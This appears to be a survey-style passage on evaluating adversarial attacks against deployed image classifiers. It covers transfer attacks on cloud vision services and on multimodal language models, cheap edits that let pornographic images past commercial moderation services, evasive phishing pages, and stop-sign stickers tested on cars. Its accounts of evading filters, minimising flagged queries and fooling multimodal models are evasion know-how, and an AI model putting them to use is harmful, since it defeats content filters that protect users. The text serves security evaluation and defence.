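Attackers can also combine queries with transfer by querying the target to label the surrogate's training pictures. Jalwana and colleagues did this with 10,000 pictures per class, all close to the target's decision boundary. They reported a gain of only 5.1% over plain transfer for their two-class surrogates.

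### Commercial vision services

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) was a large test of transfer attacks on major cloud platforms that varied both the surrogate and the attack. Several laboratory findings did not carry over. Adversarial examples made on simpler surrogates did not reliably transfer better, and no surrogate design was best throughout. Earlier work had linked transfer to κ, the logit margin in the Carlini and Wagner attack, but on the commercial services the gap between softmax values predicted transfer and the gap between logits did not. This is plausible because the scale of logits varies greatly between networks.

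In November 2025, Niu and colleagues tested nine transfer attacks on the general image-labelling services of four Chinese cloud providers. The table shows the results for GGS, the most effective of the nine. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Service | Correct, unaltered | Correct, attacked | Wrong under attack, all images | Overturned, of those first correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
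| Alibaba | 81.3% | 15.7% | 84.3% | 80.7% |
| Tencent | 47.0% | 13.9% | 86.1% | 70.4% |
| Baidu | 48.5% | 10.9% | 89.1% | 77.5% |
| Huawei | 64.3% | 21.7% | 78.3% | 66.3% |
| Average | 60.3% | 15.6% | 84.5% | 74.2% |

Someone who saw only the attacked pictures could report a success rate of 84.5%, although the services had labelled 39.7% of the pictures wrongly before the attack. The baseline also changes the comparison between services. Tencent's service looks more vulnerable than Alibaba's if every wrong answer counts, but less vulnerable if only overturned answers do. (The last column assumes that the attack never turned a wrong answer into a right one.)

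The low clean accuracy may partly result from differences between the service's labels and the test set's. A labelling service chooses from its own list, so the evaluator has to decide whether "dog" is a correct answer for a picture that the test set calls "golden retriever". A strict rule lowers clean accuracy, and it can also wrongly count an attack as successful when a small alteration changes the answer from "golden retriever" to "dog".

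Niu and colleagues give no sample size with these results, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also ran tests on Baidu's interface in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, as did Du and colleagues. Du and colleagues used 50 pictures, so the interval around their result is 16 points wide.

The same team also made pictures using three surrogates together and tested them on five multimodal models (language models that accept pictures) from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Average accuracy fell from 79.2% to 47.5%, so the attack overturned about 40% of the correct answers.

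### FRA-Attack on multimodal models

In May 2026, *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues) presented FRA-Attack, a newer attack with a harder goal. It alters a source picture so that a multimodal model describes an unrelated target picture instead. The surrogates are three versions of CLIP, an openly available network that matches pictures with text. The attack pulls the source picture's internal features towards those of the target picture. It also weakens the fine-grained part of the gradient, which the team considers specific to the surrogate.

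The main test used 1,000 pairs of pictures, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 300 steps. Yuan and colleagues asked each model to describe both the altered picture and the target picture. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a success and also reported results for other cut-offs.

| Similarity required | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
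|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.3 | 75.4% | 94.2% | 84.4% |
| Above 0.5 | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| Above 0.7 | 26.8% | 58.5% | 32.5% |
| Above 0.9 | 3.8% | 12.1% | 4.0% |

The same altered pictures thus give a success rate of 75% or 4% on GPT-5.4, depending on the cut-off. The instructions to GPT-4o give some support for a cut-off of 0.5, because they reserve higher scores for descriptions of the same subject. As a check, the team extracted up to three key nouns from each of 100 target descriptions and looked for them in the description of the matching altered picture. For GPT-5.4, at least one noun appeared in 73% of cases and all of them in 20%.

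A judge can also count an accidental similarity as a success. Yuan and colleagues ran four older attacks on 100 pairs, which gives a rough idea of how often this happens. At the 0.5 cut-off, none of the four succeeded on any of the three models in the table, so accidental matches there must be rare. On Gemma 3 27B, an open model, the judge counted 9% to 16% of pairs as successes at the same cut-off, and 54% to 68% at 0.3. This is more likely because Gemma's descriptions of unrelated pictures are often alike than because the attacks work better on it. FRA-Attack's 28.0% on Gemma may therefore include many accidental matches. Running the judge on unaltered source pictures would show how many.

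The perturbation budget affected FRA-Attack's success rate even more than the main test suggests. On 100 pairs, the average rate across the three models was 4.0% at 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. The team said it wanted the altered picture to look the same as the original. In the comparison of face photographs described earlier, people usually noticed changes of 16/255. They did little better than guessing at 4/255, but FRA-Attack rarely succeeds at that budget.

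Success rose with more computation, from 29.0% after 50 steps to 48.7% after 100, 60.0% after 300 and 62.3% after 500, though with 100 pairs the last increase could be chance. The choice of surrogates had a larger effect. Replacing the three CLIP networks with one reduced success to 6% on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% on Gemini 3 Flash. Letting the models reason before answering changed the results by less than 3 points, which suggests that the error arises when the model first processes the picture.

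These tests prompted the model to describe a picture, and none involved a security filter. A targeted description is in one way harder to achieve than evasion, because the model has to report particular false content. But to evade a filter, an attack must keep the model from detecting the original content, which these tests did not measure. The instructions given to GPT-4o allowed a high score for a description with extra information, as long as it did not contradict the target. A description that mentioned both the target's subject and the original's could therefore count as a success, even though a filter looking for the original might still block the picture. An attacker also may not need an optimised perturbation to get past a moderation service, as the next section describes.

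### Between the upload and the classifier

A service usually resizes an uploaded picture before passing it to its classifier, and may also crop or compress it. Suppose it halves the width and height by averaging each block of four pixels. If an attack changes the pixels in a block by +8, −8, −8 and +8, the changes cancel out, but if it changes all four by +8, the full change remains. JPEG compression also tends to discard fine patterns and keep broad ones. Two attacks with the same ℓ∞ budget can therefore differ greatly in how much of their change reaches the classifier.

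Yuan and colleagues applied three such operations to their altered pictures before submitting them, again using 100 pairs. The averages are across the three models' results.

| Operation | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 82% | 55% | 60% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 48% | 80% | 55% | 61% |
| Cropping to 90%, then enlarging | 59% | 83% | 63% | 68% |
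| Slight blur | 3% | 29% | 22% | 18% |

Compression made no clear difference, and cropping did not help the defender. The blur was mild, with each pixel keeping about three fifths of its own value, but it removed most of the attack's effect. Yuan and colleagues did not design the attack for blurred inputs, so this result does not show that blurring is a reliable defense. An adaptive attacker could account for the blur when computing the attack on the surrogate.

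Panebianco and colleagues found that compression weakened query attacks much more. They altered pictures of cats to make a laboratory network label them as dogs, using 150 pictures per attack and a budget of 0.1 (about 25 levels). They counted an altered picture as surviving JPEG compression if its score for "dog" fell by less than 0.05. Only 2.0% of the pictures from the SimBA attack survived, compared with 15.3% for Square Attack and 18.7% for ECLIPSE, the team's own method.

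The stopping rule is one likely reason. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the score for the target class passes 0.5, so its images have little margin. Compression lowered that score by a median of 0.15, enough to take it from 0.51 to 0.36. FRA-Attack runs for a fixed number of steps and may leave a larger margin.

An attack that survives compression may still be easy to detect. ECLIPSE's designers trained simple classifiers to distinguish altered pictures from originals by their frequency patterns. The area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.96 for Square Attack, 0.73 for a version of SimBA that changes low frequencies, 0.63 for plain SimBA and 0.50 for ECLIPSE. The designers think that Square Attack withstands compression because it overlays large squares on the picture, and that its high-frequency traces come from the noise it starts with. ECLIPSE both withstood compression and escaped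 detection, but it was tested against only one type of detector, which its designers chose.

The classifier behind an interface can also change without notice. If an operator updates it between the test of the unaltered pictures and the test of the altered ones, the difference between the two results reflects both the attack and the update. Evaluators can limit this problem by submitting both versions of each picture close together in time and recording the date. In the Chinese cloud test, the momentum attack left 25.0% of pictures correctly labelled on Huawei's service and a close variant left 49.8%, although the two differed by less than 5 percentage points on each of the other services. The cause might be an update, a small sample or a misprint, but outsiders cannot tell which.

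### The cost of a flagged query

Laboratory studies of query attacks usually report the number of queries needed. Panebianco and colleagues allowed Square Attack up to 10,000 iterations per image and SimBA up to 100,000. If each iteration took one query and an operator set a hypothetical limit of 1,000 queries a day, the longest runs would take 10 days for Square Attack and 100 days for SimBA. Operators can also look for series of nearly identical uploads, which is called a stateful defence. Panebianco and colleagues note that newer attacks can get around such defences, but that a firewall may still flag the sudden rise in traffic.

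Counting total queries gives each one equal weight, which doesn't suit a security filter. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that queries the filter flags as harmful are far worse for the attacker, because they can lead to throttling or a suspended account. Existing decision-based attacks made many such queries. Their redesigned attacks cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but often needed many more queries overall.

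A search that uses fewer queries can trigger more flags. Suppose an attacker is looking for the classifier's boundary between a permitted picture and a banned one 64 steps away. Repeated halving finds it in six queries, but on average about three of them land on the banned side and get flagged. Starting from the permitted picture and advancing one step at a time causes only one flag but may need 63 queries. If a service closes an account after three flags but hardly limits permitted uploads, only the second method is likely to finish.

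A transfer attack needs just one query per picture, so rate limits and checks for similar uploads hardly affect it. However, the filter still flags every altered banned picture it recognises. If a transferred picture gets past the filter 28% of the time, the attacker should expect about 2.6 flags for each success. An evaluation of a filter therefore needs to report both flagged and total queries per success, for transfer attacks as well as query attacks.

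## Online filters for harmful images and phishing pages

Someone who posts a banned picture does not need to hide the editing, so changes much cruder than the optimised perturbations in the previous section may be enough to evade a filter. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) tested seven such edits on three commercial moderation services: OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch. The edits recolour a picture, blur it or add random noise, and the attacker needs no surrogate model or knowledge of the service.

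### Three moderation services, one sample

The study, from July 2026, used about 600,000 queries. The team compared the three services on a random sample of 1,000 pornographic pictures and ran the wider tests only on OpenAI's service, which is free. They first submitted each picture unaltered and kept those that the service flagged as unsafe. The attack success rate is the percentage of these pictures that the service classified as safe after they were edited.

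The table shows results for one fixed colour change. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, and the final column assumes that pictures the service passed before the change also pass after it.

| Service | Flagged unaltered | Attack success rate | 95% interval | Let through, of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 962 | 43.97% | 41% to 47% | 46.1% |
| Google | 985 | 6.29% | 4.9% to 8.0% | 7.7% |
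| OpenAI | 912 | 8.11% | 6.5% to 10.1% | 16.2% |

Sampling error cannot explain Amazon's figure, but it could explain the 1.8-point difference between Google and OpenAI. That difference grows to 8.5 points in the last column because OpenAI's service had already passed 88 of the unaltered pictures, while Google's had passed only 15. The team wanted to isolate the effect of the edit, and the success rate does that. A platform that wants to keep such pictures out also needs the last column, though OpenAI's policy may allow some of the 88.

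Another fixed colour change succeeded more often against OpenAI's service (4.17% of the flagged pictures) than against Amazon's (1.77%) or Google's (1.12%).

### How labels become decisions

OpenAI's service returns a yes-or-no flag, so the company sets the threshold. Amazon's returns labels and Google's returns likelihoods, so Alecci and colleagues had to write their own rules for which pictures counted as unsafe. They counted a picture as unsafe at Amazon if the service returned any moderation label, and at Google if the service gave a rating of "likely" or "very likely" to at least one of the categories they considered.

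Under the "any label" rule, an edited picture evades Amazon's filter only if it loses every label, so the high success rate doesn't come from a lax rule. About 423 pictures evaded the filter. A customer who blocked pictures only for certain labels, or only above a certain score, would let through at least as many edited pictures. The success rate could still be higher or lower, because that customer would also flag fewer of the originals.

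Google's result depends more on which likelihood levels and categories the rule counts as unsafe. If the team had also counted the middle of the likelihood scale, fewer edited pictures might have passed. Google has separate categories for adult content and suggestive ("racy") content. If the rule includes both, an explicit picture that the edit moves from adult to racy still counts as caught.

A fair comparison would set all three services to the same false-alarm rate on harmless pictures (see the section on operating thresholds). Alecci and colleagues report no false-alarm rates, so Google's service may have a better classifier, or it may flag more pictures of every kind, including harmless ones such as beach photographs.

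### Harm that survives the edit

In the wider tests, OpenAI's service flagged only 704 of the 3,010 pictures in UnsafeBench, a collection that includes sexual, violent and self-harm content, and 1,337 of the 11,605 in Hateful Memes. The colour change from the table succeeded on 34.66% of the flagged pictures in UnsafeBench and 21.47% of those in Hateful Memes. OpenAI's documentation lists hate as a category for text only, so the service presumably flagged the memes for other reasons, such as violence. The 21.47% is therefore weak evidence of how well hateful memes evade a filter that looks for hate.

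Noise and blur have an adjustable strength, and at full strength they can destroy a picture. One kind of noise changed OpenAI's decision on every flagged picture at some tested strength. To compare the services, the team therefore used the strongest edit of each picture whose MS-SSIM, one of the similarity scores described under the perturbation budget, stayed above a chosen limit. This limit didn't apply to the fixed colour changes. At a limit of 0.6, one kind of noise succeeded on 45.53% of the flagged pictures at Amazon, 31.68% at Google and 30.37% at OpenAI. Google's service thus looks robust to the colour change but not to noise.

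A similarity score is also a weak measure of whether an edited picture is still harmful. Because it averages over the whole picture, it may hardly change when an edit hides the small area that makes the picture harmful. It can also fall sharply when an edit changes the colours, even if viewers still recognise the picture at once. Alecci and colleagues describe the content as still recognisable, but report no test with viewers.

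An evaluator could show the edited pictures to people who have not seen the originals and ask whether each one breaks the rule. Then

harmful success rate = attack success rate × share of successful pictures that still break the rule

If reviewers decided that 95% of the recoloured pictures that got past Amazon's filter still broke the rule, but only half of the noisy ones did, the success rate would fall from 44% to 42% for recoloured pictures and from 46% to 23% for noisy ones. The drawback of this review is that people have to look at harmful material.

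### A deployed phishing detector

A phishing page imitates a well-known website to collect passwords or card numbers. It has to get past a filter and still fool a person, which limits how much its maker can alter it. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) use phishing as one of three case studies to argue that real attackers rely on simple tactics.

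For *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) received data from a security company's operational detector, which uses deep learning to compare the look of a page with the brands it may be imitating. Such commercial detectors pass a page if it is identical to a stored page of a real brand. Otherwise, they calculate a confidence score for the page's imitation of each brand and act on the highest one. They classify the page as phishing if that score is high and as harmless if it is low. Pages with a score in the middle go into a queue for human analysts, whose verdicts help to improve the detector.

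According to slides by Apruzzese (2023), the company's detector was "uncertain" in July 2022 about some 9,000 samples, which lay close to its decision boundary. The project page for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 "evasive" pages. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) lists blurry logos and added background patterns among the tactics in these 100 pages, and neither tactic requires computing a gradient. Draganovic and colleagues likewise found that most of the several hundred pages they received from a company in late 2022 were poorly made.

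Later papers call the 9,000 samples "evasions" or "false negatives", but readers can't calculate a miss rate from the samples alone. They would also need to know how many phishing pages the detector blocked and how many it passed with a low score. The second number isn't available from the company's queue, because analysts see only pages with mid-range scores.

That gap weakens the case study as evidence about attackers. An optimised attack that worked well would push the score far below the middle range, and the detector would pass the page without review. The review queue collects attempts that partly succeeded, so crude tactics would dominate it whether or not subtle attacks were also getting through.

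Analysts could find some of the phishing pages a detector missed by reviewing a random sample of low-scoring pages, but nearly all of these are ordinary websites. If one in 10,000 were phishing, analysts would have to review about 10,000 pages to find one. It would take less work to start from pages that victims or banks report and look up their detector scores.

Apruzzese also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI system failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. An attack enters such a collection only if somebody notices it and works out the method, so the absence of entries is weak evidence too.

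### The cheapest method that works

The economic argument doesn't depend on that sample. An attacker wants the most successes for the least money and time, and has no reason to compute a perturbation if a blurred logo is enough to evade the filter. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore ask researchers to include the attacker's money and time in their threat models.

Let c be the cost of one attempt, p its chance of success and f the extra cost of a failure, such as a closed account. If the attacker keeps trying until an attempt succeeds,

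expected cost per success = [c + (1 − p) · f] / p

Suppose a simple edit takes 1 minute and works 30% of the time, while an optimised one takes 60 minutes and works 90% of the time. If the attacker can retry immediately after a failure, a success takes on average about 3 minutes with the simple edit and 67 with the optimised one. If each failure adds an hour because the attacker has to set up a new account, the averages are 143 and 73 minutes. The fastest method can therefore change when the operator punishes failures more heavily, or when somebody publishes a program that makes optimised attacks as quick as simple ones. What attackers did in 2022 reflects the penalties and tools of that time.

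*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) collects counterexamples from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In one case, a data leak exposed information about a detector made by the security company Proofpoint. The attackers trained a copy, attacked it with white-box methods and used the results to evade the original. Computing gradients was worthwhile because the leak had made a good copy easy to train. The paper also describes a recurring pattern in which attackers first find a way to query the model without limit. Because the catalogue mixes attacks found in the wild with tests by security teams, its cases show that such attacks are feasible but don't show that criminals use them often.

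### Research detectors on real phishing pages

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoided part of the selection problem by taking pages from a feed of reported phishing addresses, regardless of how a detector might score them. They gathered 451,514 pages that imitate 270 brands and retrained seven published detectors on common sets of reference images. The table gives their results with the larger reference set. The columns for phishing pages show the share detected, and "known" brands are those in the reference set. The seventh detector, DynaPhish, relies on costly web searches, so the team ran it on only 4,190 of the pages, where it detected 22.0%. It flagged no harmless pages.

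| Detector | Phishing, known brands | Phishing, all brands | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | 66.2% | 52.7% | 0% |
| Phishpedia | 88.0% | 70.5% | 16.2% |
| Involution | 84.8% | 66.7% | 4.0% |
| PhishZoo | 86.4% | 86.3% | 93.9% |
| VisualPhishNet | 40.6% | 41.3% | 13.5% |
| EMD | 31.3% | 30.3% | 26.4% |

PhishZoo has the highest detection rate across all brands but is useless as a filter, because it flags harmless pages even more often than phishing pages. The zero false-alarm rates for PhishIntention and DynaPhish are less certain than the sample size of 2,500 harmless pages implies, because those pages are monthly snapshots of only 100 websites. If the snapshots of one site always gave the same result, the test would amount to 100 trials, and zero false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The detection rates also don't describe everyday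 traffic, because the team took at most 1,000 pages from each group of similar-looking ones, which gives rare designs extra weight.

Ji and colleagues then manually reviewed 1,000 missed pages for each of six detectors. For the four that match logos, between 35% and 76% of the misses involved a visible difference, such as a missing logo, changed colours or added text. In the other 24% to 65%, the logo looked much like the real one. The team suggests that attackers may have manipulated some of these logos to stay below the detection threshold.

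The similar-looking misses could be the subtle attacks that the company's queue could not reveal, but they have simpler explanations. A weak detector misses faithful copies even when nobody has altered them to evade it, and PhishZoo, the least reliable of the four, had the largest share of similar-looking misses. Some visible differences may also be accidental. Outdated logos accounted for 19.4% of Phishpedia's misses, and a phisher who copied an old page may not have meant to evade anything. The phishers were probably trying to evade deployed filters, not these research models, and the feed contains only pages that somebody reported.

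In a controlled test to measure the effect of logo edits separately from the intention behind them, the team altered the logos of 110 brands on screenshots of their real pages and paired the screenshots with look-alike web addresses. The table shows how many the detectors still caught.

| Logo | PhishIntention | Phishpedia |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 23.9% | 67.7% |
| Visible edits, average | 18.6% | 53.0% |
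| Computed perturbations, average | 21.0% | 58.8% |
| Most effective visible edit | 0.8% | 11.4% |

Visible edits lowered detection more than computed perturbations did, which supports the argument about cost. Perturbations designed for a specific detector might lower detection more than the computed ones tested here. The averages understate what an attacker can achieve, since a phisher can choose the edit that works best for each brand.

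### The whole pipeline

Testing attacks on only the logo matcher can give a misleading picture of how well the whole phishing filter works. PhishIntention flags a page only if it finds a logo, matches it to a brand, finds that the web address isn't the brand's own, and detects a request for a password. Requiring all four keeps false alarms down but lets some phishing pages through. Roughly half of the 4,190 sampled phishing pages didn't count as asking for a password, so better logo matching could not have caught them.

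If a filter flags a page only when three independent checks all succeed, and each succeeds on 95% of phishing pages, the filter catches about 86% of them (0.95³). An attacker can evade it by defeating any one check. Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) designed separate evasion attacks on PhishIntention and DynaPhish because earlier tests had left a gap between reported and actual robustness.

When any one layer can block a page, adding layers reduces the number of harmful pages that get through. If a list of known phishing addresses misses 40% of pages and an image detector independently misses 30%, only 12% get past both. Each layer also adds its own false alarms. Human review and user reports can add layers to a moderation service in the same way. Alecci and colleagues measured only the services' outputs, and they recommend using the services as one layer among several.

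### Whether altered pages still deceive people

In the 2024 user studies, Yuan and colleagues tested how well people can tell phishing pages from real ones. They recruited 470 people in the United States and told them that the study was about phishing. Each person judged 15 screenshots, seven of real websites and eight of phishing pages. Half of the participants saw unaltered phishing pages. The other half saw four that the team had edited to evade its own detector and four from the company's 100 evasive pages.

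| Phishing pages | Recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% |
| Edited: images at the foot of the page | 53% |
| Edited: visible password | 56% |
| Edited: new background | 50% |
| Edited: spelling mistakes | 85% |
| Real evasive pages | 63% |

Three of the four laboratory edits made no statistically significant difference to how often participants recognized phishing pages, but the fourth, adding spelling mistakes, made the pages easier to recognize. Participants also noticed the real evasive pages more often than unaltered phishing pages, so evasion made the attackers' pages less deceptive. That comparison is limited because the evasive pages covered only eight of the 15 brands and came from the set of 100, which lacked low-scoring pages. The laboratory edits were also aimed at a different kind of detector, the team's own, which read a page's code rather than its image.

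An attack succeeds only if it passes both tests:

success per visitor = chance of passing the filter × chance of deceiving the visitor

Unaltered phishing pages deceived people 49% of the time, real evasive pages 37%, and pages with added spelling mistakes 15%. If adding the mistakes tripled a page's chance of passing the filter from 20% to 60%, its chance of both passing and deceiving a visitor would still fall, from 9.8% to 9.0%. On these figures, the edits made to the real evasive pages help a phisher only if they raise the chance of passing the filter by more than about a third.

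The 37% figure probably understates the danger, because people who expect phishing look for it. Draganovic and colleagues did not mention phishing to their 126 participants. They asked only whether a screenshot showed the page of a popular brand, on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The average rating was about 4 for the 18 evasive pages and about 4.5 for the first five. The most convincing pages came first, so the later ratings may have been lower because participants grew suspicious, because the pages were less convincing, or both. Agreeing that a page belongs to a brand also does not mean that someone would enter a password there, and the study had no unaltered phishing pages for comparison.

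### Time until the filter is updated

A success rate is measured at one moment, but a filter's operator can respond, so the number of banned pictures that get through also depends on how long an edit keeps working. If someone uploads 100 banned pictures a day, an edit that works 90% of the time but stops working after a day gets 90 through, while one that works 30% of the time for a month gets about 900 through.

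Some updates take little work. Ji and colleagues added 103 logo images to a reference set of 3,064, and Phishpedia's detection rate for known brands rose from 74.5% to 88.0%. But updates have to come quickly because phishing pages are often short-lived. The team's crawler ran every minute and still failed to load 61% of the reported addresses, mostly because of closed servers and network errors. If a filter adds a new logo a week later, the original phishing page may already be gone, though the update will still help against the next page with the same logo.

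None of these studies measured how long an edit kept working. An evaluator could apply the same edit to new pictures every week and record when the success rate falls by half. The pictures have to be new because the operator may have added the old ones to a list of known files without making the classifier any better at recognising the edit.

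## Physical objects in front of cameras

An attacker who uploads a picture can set every pixel in it, but one who puts a sticker on a road sign controls only the sticker, and the resulting pixel values depend on the light, the distance and the camera.

### Why a pixel budget does not describe a sticker

A black sticker on white lettering can lower the pixels it covers by some 200 levels in full sun and by far fewer in poor light, while the rest of the picture stays the same. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 rules out such a sticker altogether. An ℓ0 budget, which counts changed pixels, seems to fit better, but the count changes as the camera moves. An object's width in a picture is roughly

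width in pixels = F × W / D

where W is its real width, D its distance and F the focal length of the lens, expressed in pixels. With F = 1,000, a stop sign 75 cm wide takes up 15 pixels at 50 m and 150 pixels at 5 m. A square sticker 5 cm wide covers a single pixel at 50 m and 100 pixels at 5 m, so one sticker has two very different ℓ0 sizes within a few seconds of driving.

The threat model for a physical attack should describe the object's size and position, the colours a printer can reproduce, and whether passers-by would notice anything. Glasses with a printed frame cover a fixed part of the face but sit differently on each wearer, and a printed shirt folds as its wearer walks. An evaluator can measure the pixel change in any one photograph, but it will differ in the next.

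### From the object to the classifier

Printing alters the pattern because inks cannot match every colour on a screen. Sunlight, shade and the camera's automatic exposure then change its brightness and contrast. A flat sign looks narrower when viewed at an angle, and at 60 degrees from head-on it appears half as wide. Movement also blurs the pattern. A car at 30 mph travels 13 cm during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, so if it crosses the view of the camera described above at a distance of 10 m, each point on it smears over about 13 pixels. Resizing and compression then alter the image further, as they do with uploaded pictures.

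Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues (2025) report that their altered images still worked, including against a licence-plate detector, after they printed the images and photographed the prints with a phone. This tests the effects of the printer and the lens, but not of a moving car or a change in the weather.

The software that processes the camera's images is often an object detector, which has to find the objects in a whole scene, draw a box around each one and label it. A plain classifier receives a picture already cropped to one object. An attack on a detector can aim to make it miss the object entirely or to change the label.

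### Averaging over conditions

To make a pattern work under varied viewing conditions, attackers use expectation over transformation, which also defeats randomised defences. They randomly draw many sets of conditions, such as a distance, an angle, a brightness and an amount of blur. To hide a stop sign, they look for the pattern that gives the detector the lowest average score for "stop sign" across these draws.

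An average success rate can conceal a condition under which the attack always fails. Suppose one pattern hides a sign every time at three distances and never at a fourth, while another hides it 70% of the time at all four. The first pattern has the higher average success rate, 75% compared with 70%. But a car that drives through all four distances will detect the sign with the first pattern on every trip, and will miss the sign with the second on about 24% of trips (0.7⁴) if the four outcomes are independent.

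Frames from one video are not independent trials, because they show one sticker on one drive in one kind of light. Ten seconds of video at 20 frames a second gives 200 frames, but the 5.5-point margin of error for an 80% success rate over 200 independent trials does not apply to them. The numbers of drives and separately made stickers are better measures of the sample size than the number of frames.

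### The stop-sign dispute

In 2017 researchers disagreed about whether physical attacks threatened cars. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving vehicle. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (first circulated in 2017, presented at a conference in 2018), they reported that the classifier gave their chosen wrong label in 84.8% of the video frames and in all of the laboratory pictures.

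Jiajun Lu and three co-authors had found in their experiments that a network correctly classified most pictures of an altered sign when the distance and angle varied. In October 2017 they replied to the sticker attack with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the stickered signs, and both still detected the signs. They argued that the original test of the sticker attack had cropped each frame to the sign and resized it, which removed much of the effect of distance and angle. They wrote that "there is currently no evidence that such patterns exist," referring to patterns that fool a detector under all these distortions.

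The two results are compatible because the teams measured different things. Eykholt's team counted an attack as successful when a classifier mislabelled a cropped frame, while Lu's team required a detector to miss the sign in the full scene. Lu's test is more relevant to a car, but it showed only that those particular stickers failed against detectors Eykholt's team had not designed them to fool.

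Later in 2018 Eykholt's team attacked a detector directly. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists that attack's success rate as 63.5% on the detector it was built for and 18.9% on another. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first physical attack on a commercial recognition system and reported that its altered signs consistently fooled a car in real driving. Neither the 2018 nor the 2019 paper could show how many other cars would be fooled.

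### Thirty combinations in four cars

Wang and colleagues presented their study in February 2025 at NDSS, a security conference. They borrowed or rented four cars of model year 2023 or 2024, which they do not identify individually, and tested three published hiding attacks: RP2 from Eykholt's team, SIB from 2019 and FTE from 2022. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. On the original test set-ups, two of the rebuilt attacks came within 3 points of their published success rates, and the third exceeded its published rate by 24 points.

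The team designed the stickers on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed-limit signs. These five pairs of car and sign, with three attacks and two surrogates, gave 30 combinations, and the team tested each in three drives. All drives were on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 m from the sign, at 5 mph.

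An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or at the moment of passing a speed limit sign. The table's memory column comes from a separate experiment, described below.

| Car and sign | Unaltered sign shown | Car remembers a sign that disappears | Successful combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, stop | 3 of 3 | No | 0 of 6 |
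| C2, stop | 3 of 3 | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2, 25 mph | 3 of 3 | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3, 25 mph | 3 of 3 | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4, 25 mph | 3 of 3 | Yes | 0 of 6 |

The overall success rate was 2 in 30, or 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between laboratory models. Both successful combinations worked on all three drives. One of them was RP2, which had the lowest published transfer rate. FTE, which had the highest at 89.8% and had fooled a commercial car in its original paper, failed on every drive.

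Three drives are too few to estimate the success rate of any single combination precisely. If all three fail, the true rate could still be as high as 63%, and if all three succeed, it could be as low as 37%. The team replies that each drive already gives the car many chances to recognise the sign, so a few more drives would probably not have changed the outcome. It adds that 30 drives per combination would take at least ten hours per car, and the light would change during that time.

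The paper estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is too high because it counts all sales of five brands, while the team tested only one model from each of four brands. The team named a fifth model to keep the four anonymous. The four brands together account for between 19% and 30% of sales, depending on which brand was not tested, and other models of the same brand may use different software.

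### Success per frame and success per journey

Wang and colleagues tested how long four cars retain a detected sign. They parked each car, displayed a sign for one or three seconds, and then hid it for up to a minute. Three of the four cars still reacted to the sign when they drove past its former position, whereas ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most. The team calls this "spatial memorization" because the car discards the detection only after passing the sign's location.

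With such a memory, a hiding attack has to work every time the car could recognise the sign, and a single failure is enough for the car to store it. An attack that makes a false sign appear needs to work only once. If a journey contains m moments at which the car could recognise and store a sign, and h_j and a_j are the two attacks' success rates at moment j, then

hiding succeeds per journey = h_1 × h_2 × … × h_m

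false sign succeeds per journey = 1 − (1 − a_1) × (1 − a_2) × … × (1 − a_m)

If the outcomes at four moments in a journey are independent, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds on 66% of journeys, because it must work at all four. A false sign that works 10% of the time at each moment succeeds on 34% of journeys, because it only has to work once.

The team applied these formulas to the three hiding attacks in a white-box test on laboratory detectors, using printed patterns and a stop sign outdoors. The table shows how often each attack hid the sign at different distances.

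| Distance | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average per frame | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Estimate per journey | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

The RP2 attack hides the sign from the detector almost perfectly beyond 20 m but usually fails between 5 and 10 m, where the driver still needs the warning. In transfer tests on six other detectors, the average success rate of the three attacks was 39.1% when measured per frame but 12.6% when measured per journey.

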